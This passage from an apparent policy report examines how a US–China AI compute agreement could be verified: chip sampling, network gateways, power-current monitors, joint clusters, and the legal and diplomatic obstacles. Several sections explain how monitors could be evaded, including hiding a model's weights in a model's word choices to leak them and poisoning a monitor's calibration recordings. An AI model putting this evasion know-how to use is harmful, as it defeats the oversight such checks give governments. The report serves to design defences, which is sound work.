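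Aarne and Petrie expect a mixture, which seems most practical. Governments could adapt existing software and processor designs and work together on the enclosure. They would probably start with an interim standard based on whatever was available, which would be easier to break but could be ready sooner.

### Checking what the factory made

Both sides could agree on a design and still not know whether the factory followed it. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed ways to confirm that a chip matches its design and found that no single technique gives enough protection. A cheat could hide extra circuits in a component licensed from another company, alter the silicon in ways that are very hard to see, or swap one piece of silicon for another during packaging. A software update couldn't fix any of these changes. Harack and colleagues say that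 inspectors can't feasibly check the entire structure of a finished cutting-edge chip, because the techniques that might work would destroy it.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore have each bloc post a representative at the factories making guarantee processors, with cameras running all the time. Some machines might be locked to make only the approved design unless an international body authorised a change. The factory would send its chips to testing laboratories at random, and an independent body would run the tests. Customers would also receive a random mix of finished devices, so a government that corrupted one batch couldn't arrange to buy it.

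Examiners would then take about one finished device in 1,000 and test it thoroughly, including whether it disables itself when someone tampers with it. They would image the circuits of at least some of these devices in detail. If a cheat had slipped n compromised devices into production, the chance that the sample included at least one would be:

chance = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

With 1,000 compromised devices this comes to 63%, the figure Aarne and Petrie give. A footnote in their paper describes the formula as the chance that the sample misses all of them, but that chance is 37%. The table applies the formula to other numbers and shows how much each group of devices could compute in 100 days if each device ran at 40% of an H100's full speed.

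| Compromised devices | Chance that the sample includes one | Possible FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 3.5 × 10²³ |
| 290 | 25% | 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 2,900 | 95% | 10²⁵ |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |

Sampling would therefore work well against a cheat trying to break a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, but badly against one trying to break a cap of 10²⁴, which takes fewer devices. It would be almost useless against someone trying to steal a model, who might need only one compromised device. Testing one device in 100 instead of one in 1,000 would raise the chance of sampling at least one of 100 compromised devices from 10% to 63%, at ten times the cost.

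The figures also hold only if examiners recognise a compromised device when they inspect it. If only detailed imaging could reveal the change, and examiners imaged one sampled device in ten, the effective sampling rate would be one in 10,000. The chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices would then fall from 63% to about 10%. Sampling at the factory also cannot detect tampering after delivery.

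### Checking from outside the chip

These difficulties make it tempting to monitor AI chips from outside instead of modifying them. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check an agreement independently of the others. One uses security features in the chips. Two use outside equipment, one with network taps that copy the data passing between chips and the other with sensors that measure things such as power. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

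The human layers could be ready soonest, since governments already know how to run them. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to their government. A secret training run on thousands of chips would involve many engineers, but a government that controlled them and their families might keep them quiet. Harack and colleagues therefore wouldn't rely mainly on staff to verify an agreement.

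For the technical layers, Harack and colleagues and Baker and colleagues both depend on a small computing cluster that the two governments would control together. The data centre under inspection would keep its models and data private, but commit to what they were by handing over a hash of each record. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the string, but nobody can work backwards from the string to the data. A check would have five steps:

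1. Equipment on the cables hashes the data that enters and leaves the data centre. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
2. The inspectors choose some of the hashes at random.
3. The operator sends the matching data, along with the code and model, to the jointly controlled cluster.
4. The cluster confirms that the data match the hashes, and reruns the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result.
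5. The inspectors learn whether the work passed, and neither government's staff sees the other's secrets.

The inspectors would not have to rerun everything. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 random challenges would give a 96% chance of catching an operator who had misreported one record in 1,000, however large the data centre.

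The rerun has to match the original closely, which is difficult because the same model can give slightly different answers depending on the hardware, the software version and which other requests the chip was handling at the time. The operator would have to record these details as well. Scher and colleagues, whose draft agreement requires reruns, cite a precedent in the 1991 START treaty, which required each country to supply the equipment and formatting information that the other needed to read its missile recordings.

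The governments would also have to decide where to put the cluster. If it were in China or America, the host government could seize it on leaving the agreement. Harack and colleagues treat the location as a political choice that affects how safe each side would feel if the agreement collapsed. They suggest studying data centres in containers for military users who want to keep their computers' location secret. Inspectors could verify these data centres before the owner moved them.

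Simpler restrictions might also help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links outside it. The slow links could carry answers to users' questions but not the much larger amount of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check the links by looking at the cables, without seeing any code. At 40% of full speed, a group of 128 H100s would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP but only about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴, so the method would work best for higher caps on training compute.

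### A gateway that neither side has to trust

Equipment on the network cables raises the host–inspector problem again, because whoever builds it could rig it. The operator could hide data from the inspectors, and the inspectors could steal data from the operator. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that contains no processor both governments have to trust. Each country builds some of the components and watches the rest.

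They do this partly with optical splitters, simple pieces of glass that divide the light in a fibre so that two parties receive the same signal. A splitter on the line to the inspectors lets the operator confirm that only hashes are leaving. The operator's own equipment controls when the hashes are sent, so the inspectors' processor can't secretly send out information through the timing. Another splitter lets the inspectors check that the operator hasn't altered the hashes on the way.

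Internet traffic also contains random numbers, which an operator could replace with a hidden message. The gateway would overwrite them with numbers made by combining one from each government. Each government would commit to its number before seeing the other's, so neither could control the result. The gateway would also release traffic on a fixed schedule, so the operator couldn't hide a message in the length of the gaps between packets.

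Some hiding places would remain, the largest being the text that AI models write. An operator could make a model choose between equally plausible words according to a secret code. Even if inspectors reran the work to check it, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits of hidden information could get through in each token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak:

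200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, it could send out a secretly trained one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes the worst case, in which the operator controls everything the cluster writes. More exact reruns would reduce the leak, and DeepSeek reported in 2026 that it could make its own model's output exactly repeatable.

The gateway would also not stop a forbidden training run inside the data centre. It would only make the result harder to get out, so inspectors would need to tap the internal network or measure power use as well. They would have to check that data could not leave the building another way, such as by radio signals or power lines. The gateway would not help find hidden data centres either, a problem Cankaya and colleagues do not address.

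### What exists at the end of 2026

Researchers have tested sensors more thoroughly than the rest. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of its current. Software learned the current patterns of the chip's declared work, which was answering users' requests or sitting idle, and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, even though Kimpson tried five ways of disguising it, such as alternating it with ordinary work. When Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training in a day's work, the software caught them all, typically within three seconds.

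The method needs no examples of cheating, so it may work against tricks that nobody has anticipated. Two other studies from 2026 trained software on examples of both permitted and forbidden work. Kimpson reports that the two programs identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but that one caught only 43% of cases when the operator used a disguise that wasn't among its examples.

Kimpson's result is encouraging, though it comes from one chip and a small model (168 million parameters). The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, and inspectors could combine readings from many chips, but the problem of false alarms would need solving before anyone used the method on a large scale. Kimpson also didn't test whether an operator could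 fool the monitor by tailoring the disguise to it.

An operator could also sabotage the monitor at the start, when inspectors record the declared work on the operator's own chips so that they can recognise it later. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the half-hour or so of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely. A simple test wouldn't have revealed the sabotage, because the monitor still caught undisguised training and raised no extra false alarms. Inspectors would need close control of the machines during the recording, which brings back the intrusion that the sensor was meant to avoid. The host has reason to worry too, because Tang and colleagues' results suggest that detailed readings can reveal what kind of model is running. An information barrier might help, with a sealed computer that analysed the current and passed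 on only the alarms.

Other devices are less advanced:

| Device | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Current sensor | Test on one H200 | Tests on a whole data centre and against an operator who adapts |
| Network gateway | Software simulation at 39 million bits per second | Working hardware for links of 100 billion bits per second |
| FlexHEG or similar | Prototypes, by one team's own account | Independent attempts to break in |
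| Confidential computing | Commercial products and pilot tests | Confidence that it could resist a state |
| Jointly controlled cluster | Proposals | An agreed site, design and owner |

The evidence for the flexHEG entry is thin. A team listed in the PL Network directory says it has shown prototypes of open, tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere, and has raised seed money from philanthropists. A conference demonstration does not show that the hardware would survive months of attack by a government laboratory.

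Others are still working on designs. Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab planned to release its first design profile in late 2026 and to support working demonstrations later. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya of MIRI outlines a system that could be added to existing data centres and asks experts to point out its mistakes. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes extending today's patchwork of signed hardware checks to a whole data centre and adding tamper-evident cameras whose footage third parties could view.

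Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of concentrated work to design, build and install, whereas a new feature inside AI chips would need years to reach a meaningful share of them. They judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The next step for the network gateway would be a demonstration, which Cankaya and colleagues say could use a single AI server, one gateway and one server for the checks, and would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

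## What would have to change before denial tools could serve an agreement?

A working gateway would still leave American officials with most of the data from today's chip tools, and free to use them against the chips' owners. Making the tools serve both governments would take new laws as well as new devices. The changes would probably come in roughly this order:

1. Both governments check chips in both countries.
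2. They take joint control of the servers, keys and registry.
3. They bar use of the data for sanctions or military targeting.
4. They create a forum for disputes.
5. They agree what happens if one of them leaves.

Negotiators would still have to settle the last three before anyone exchanged data, because a government can't unlearn what it has seen.

### Checking both countries' chips

BIS gets its powers mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports and what happens to goods after they leave the United States. If Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia and installs them in Virginia, BIS generally has no authority to track them, and the Chip Security Act would not change that.

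The closest thing the US has to a domestic verification power is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden used in 2023 to demand reports from owners of very large clusters. Another president could use it to compile a list of American data centres. Letting in Chinese inspectors would be much harder, because the owners could refuse and the Constitution generally requires a warrant to search private premises.

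Congress dealt with a similar problem under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sends international inspectors to commercial chemical plants in both the United States and China. A 1998 American law lets officials ask a judge for a warrant if an owner refuses entry. Inspectors generally may not examine research or pricing data, and the president can refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. Companies would probably want the same protections for data centres. But a presidential veto would seriously weaken a compute limit, because Beijing would demand one too and either leader could use it to hide a forbidden training run.

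Chinese officials could more easily order Alibaba to list its chips than American officials could order Google to. Sharing the list with foreigners would be harder. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A 2023 revision of the counter-espionage law extended that law to documents and data that bear on national security. An engineer who gave a foreign inspector a data centre's inventory might therefore risk prosecution, unless the agreement explicitly protected them. The leaders who signed the agreement could order that protection, so this is probably a smaller obstacle than getting a law through Congress.

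### Joint control of servers and keys

Landmark servers would be easy to adapt, since each government can run its own. The keys are also fairly easy to share. A chip signs its replies with a secret key, but anyone can check the signature with a matching public key that doesn't reveal the secret one. Nvidia could give Beijing all its chips' public keys without enabling anyone to forge a reply, and Huawei could do the same for Washington.

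Each government would still have to trust that the other's list was complete. If Huawei left 10,000 chips off its list, checking signatures would not reveal the omission. Aarne and Petrie therefore want an international body to register chip factories and data centres as well as chips, so that inspectors can compare what the factories made with what the data centres declared. Members could staff the body jointly, do the checking separately, or both. Factory staff would undergo background checks for links to intelligence agencies.

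That last condition would be hard to meet. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to help with intelligence work, and American courts can order American cloud companies to hand over data they store abroad. So neither Nvidia nor Huawei could credibly promise to keep a joint registry from its own government. A more realistic option would be to give both governments identical copies and limit the registry's contents, perhaps to serial numbers, public keys and site names.

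American export rules would also hinder joint design. Showing controlled chip technology to a Chinese engineer counts as an export to China even if the engineer is in California. BIS would have to license the joint design sessions that Aarne and Petrie propose, or Congress would have to exempt them. Chinese regulators would also have to approve the exchange and the encryption, because China has its own export-control law and national encryption standards.

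### Keeping inspection data away from sanctions

BIS collects data on chips so that it can punish violations. The 2018 Act's confidentiality rule prevents public disclosure of licence applications and evidence from investigations, but BIS can still use this information to blacklist a company. The Commerce Secretary can also release it if that would serve the national interest, and congressional committees can ask for it. The number of chips that BIS had approved for China reached the press through House committee records.

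China's commerce ministry also combines these roles. It must consent to each American end-use check, and it runs China's export controls. In November 2026 it threatened countermeasures over the new American limits on remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Chinese companies could face conflicting demands from the two governments. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids them to help carry out foreign measures that discriminate against China, so a cloud company that reported a suspicious customer to American inspectors might be breaking it.

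In its 1998 law on chemical inspections, Congress barred staff of the American environmental and workplace-safety agencies from accompanying the inspectors, so that a search for chemical weapons could not become a search for other offences. A law on data centres could likewise exclude BIS and give the work to an agency with no power to punish exporters. China would need to take the job away from its commerce ministry.

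Smuggled chips would be the hardest case. If declaring them could get their owners blacklisted, the owners would hide them, and inspectors would miss much of the capacity they most needed to find. An amnesty for declared chips would remove that risk, but it would reward people who had bought them illegally. Washington might accept an amnesty for buyers if it could still prosecute the smugglers. Members of Congress who spent years trying to stop the trade would probably oppose it.

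No law could reliably stop an army from using the location of a data centre in a war. The governments could only limit the detail they exchanged, for example by leaving out floor plans and the layout of power and cooling equipment.

### A forum and a way out

A Chinese company that wants to leave BIS's Entity List has to apply to a committee of American departments. The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list. Neither Chinese companies nor their government has a seat on the committee. American companies have a similar problem in China, where ministries' decisions under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law are final.

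The United States and China created new joint bodies in 2026, including a Board of Trade. The board deals with "non-sensitive goods", which seems to exclude advanced chips, AI and export controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. A compute agreement would need something closer to the Cold War's Standing Consultative Commission, where officials could privately ask about a suspicious building and get an answer.

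The governments would also have to decide how much notice a departing party must give, whether inspectors would stay until the notice ran out, and who would keep the monitoring equipment. The ABM Treaty's six-month notice period would be longer than the 100 days that a forbidden run might take. If inspectors stayed throughout, a departing government would find it hard to finish such a run in a declared data centre before the other could respond. This protection would be only partial, because a government could restrict inspectors before it left, as Iran did while still a party to the nuclear deal.

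US presidents can leave agreements without asking Congress, as Donald Trump did with the Iran deal in 2018 and the INF Treaty in 2019. In China the legislature's standing committee formally decides whether to end a treaty, but the party leadership would make the real decision.

Recent deals have been short. In 2025 China agreed to suspend its trade countermeasures for one year in return for an American suspension, according to Tracking People's Daily's *US Factsheet Outlines China's Pledges*. In September 2026 the two countries' leaders extended the trade truce by two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An agreement that involved selling chips would have to last much longer, because China would keep the chips and they would go on working for years after the inspectors left.

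### What to keep and what to replace

Much of the technology could stay. Most of the changes concern who runs it and what they may do with the results.

| Part | Keep | Replace |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark servers | The timing method and software | A single operator |
| Chip registry | Serial numbers and shipping records | American custody, and coverage of exported chips only |
| Attestation | The signing keys inside chips | Reliance on a manufacturer's own list |
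| End-use checks | Inspectors' skill at spotting replicas and picking chips at random | Inspectors who work for BIS, and the host's power to delay |
| Customer screening | Usage logs and research into ownership | Thresholds that depend on the customer's nationality |
| Blacklists | Use against countries outside the agreement | Use against the other party |

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence would need to be split up. Its timing measurements could be part of an agreement, but its readings of chip performance could reveal too much, and they go to an American company's cloud platform. A program that only measured timing, and that both governments had examined, would be easier to accept.

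Aarne and Petrie expect the first version of any on-chip system to be improvised on particular chips. They warn that governments would not accept it for long, because worries about possible attacks would grow. They also suggest letting outside security researchers obtain randomly selected devices and try to break them. Export-control agencies seldom invite this kind of testing, but Chinese officials would have more reason to trust a device that had survived it.

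Staff may be harder to repurpose than equipment. BIS's officers know how smugglers fake a full rack, and they could teach that to new inspectors. If they became inspectors themselves, Beijing would probably suspect they still worked for BIS, since American intelligence used UN inspections to spy on Iraq.

### Does denial help or hurt the chances of an agreement?

One view is that denial gives the United States something to trade. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a broad version of this argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to restrict its adversaries' access to chips while it gained a lead in AI, then offer to share the benefits with countries that accepted its terms. He was describing a political settlement and did not propose trading chips for inspections. Baker and colleagues come closer to such a trade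 when they suggest that reliable checks could replace sweeping bans.

Some evidence suggests that pressure works. China agreed to on-site reviews in 2009, and end-use visits resumed in 2022, both after threats from BIS. Alicia Garcia Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times in November 2026 that China needed to stop the "spiral" of export controls, so Beijing would apparently still give up something to have fewer controls. But in 2009 and 2022 Washington obtained only occasional visits that the Chinese ministry could control, far less than a compute limit would need.

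Some of the tools also get funding because they help deny chips to rivals. Nvidia built its location checks under pressure over smuggling, and the Chip Security Act would require other American chipmakers to do the same. A verification programme with no commercial or security use would struggle to get as much money. However, Aarne and Petrie doubt that hardware designed for less demanding purposes would be secure enough to use between rival governments, so the saving may come mostly from reusing software, servers and experience.

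The opposing view is that denial leads China to distrust American chips and build its own, which American tools can't monitor. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, called the export controls "a failure" in May 2025 and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Chinese state media and commentators also broadly agree that more curbs will push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). Both have an interest in saying so, since Huang wanted to sell chips and Chinese commentators would like Washington to think that its controls don't work.

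Their claim is still partly right, since Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power. It is harder to show that the controls caused this. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, so it would have tried to replace foreign chips anyway. The controls probably made Chinese buyers accept domestic chips sooner. The complaints about the H20 are better evidence that denial causes distrust, because the Chinese regulator cited American proposals to track chips.

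Bessent interpreted the weak demand for Nvidia's H200 differently. He thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind" with their own chips, according to The Straits Times. If they are that far behind, Washington still has something valuable to offer. But China's refusal to buy many H200s suggests that Beijing values independence more than the chips now on offer, at least while it thinks Washington could cut off the supply again.

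Both sides of this debate tend to underrate timing. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable memory to shrink sharply by 2028, before Harack and colleagues expect governments to be able to verify what data centres compute. American chips are therefore likely to be most valuable as an incentive well before the best verification devices are ready. If Washington waits for the devices, it will probably have less to offer.

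The United States could trade chips now for the checks that already work. Suppose BIS licensed H200s to China in batches of 100,000. Before it approved each new batch, American inspectors would check 300 chips from the last one, chosen at random by serial number, and Chinese inspectors would do the same at a similar American site. If 1% of the chips at either site were missing, inspectors would have about a 95% chance of noticing. Someone who diverted 1% of every batch would have less than a 1% chance of going unnoticed in two inspections. Neither team would learn what the chips were computing, but each government would find out whether the other let inspectors choose which chips to check.

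This might fail at the start, because Beijing could decline the chips or Congress could refuse to let Chinese inspectors in. An American administration would also be giving China computing power in return for checks that could not yet enforce a compute limit. If no limit followed, critics would reasonably call that a bad bargain.

### Where the US–China talks stand

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their trade talks. Bessent led the American team and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese one. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry confirmed the dialogue on 24 September. Two days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's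 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which were nearly identical except that the Americans used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese used "AI".

War on the Rocks (2026) points out that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification mechanisms and do not limit what either country builds. It classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings, and notes that such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia announced that it would stop sharing the information about its armed forces called for by the Vienna Document, one such measure.

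Bessent described slightly more ambitious plans on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but said they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would give the two countries' engineers some practice at working together without requiring either government to show the other a model or a data centre.

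Within a week the Commerce Department announced its limits on remote access to chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) called a "relationship of strategic stability". Bessent's Treasury had helped draft the new limits, so the department that leads the AI talks also works on denial. That could make it easier to trade chips for verification in a single negotiation, but a Chinese negotiator might also wonder whether anything said about AI would be used to write the next controls.

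The leaders' understanding on military AI is also vague. Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Chinese foreign ministry was more cautious, saying that AI should remain under human control but mentioning no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has said publicly which operations count as major or, as TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes, how anyone would monitor compliance.

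A promise to keep humans in control of strikes may be even harder to verify than a compute limit. Inspectors can count chips, but a command system in which an officer approves each strike may look the same from outside as one that acts alone. Biden and Xi made a similar promise about nuclear weapons in 2024, also without any way to check it.

The governments planned another round of AI talks for 27 November, again as part of the trade negotiations, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Separately, the two militaries were working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported in early December that progress was slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days.

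Few observers expect limits on AI to follow soon. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in the American lead, which fits the view that a strong position helps diplomacy. That confidence may also make Trump see less need for limits.

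The incident channel might still become useful for verification. The Cold War hotline of 1963 eventually led to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. Governments then used the centres to send the notices their arms treaties required, such as advance warning of missile movements.

An AI channel could need evidence much sooner. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same Straits Times article, asked how Beijing or Washington would convince the other that an AI agent's break-in was not a deliberate attack. A government could offer cloud records showing who had rented the chips and when, much as a provider might under a compute limit. The two governments would have to agree in advance which records to keep, who could see them, and whether BIS could use them to blacklist the customer.
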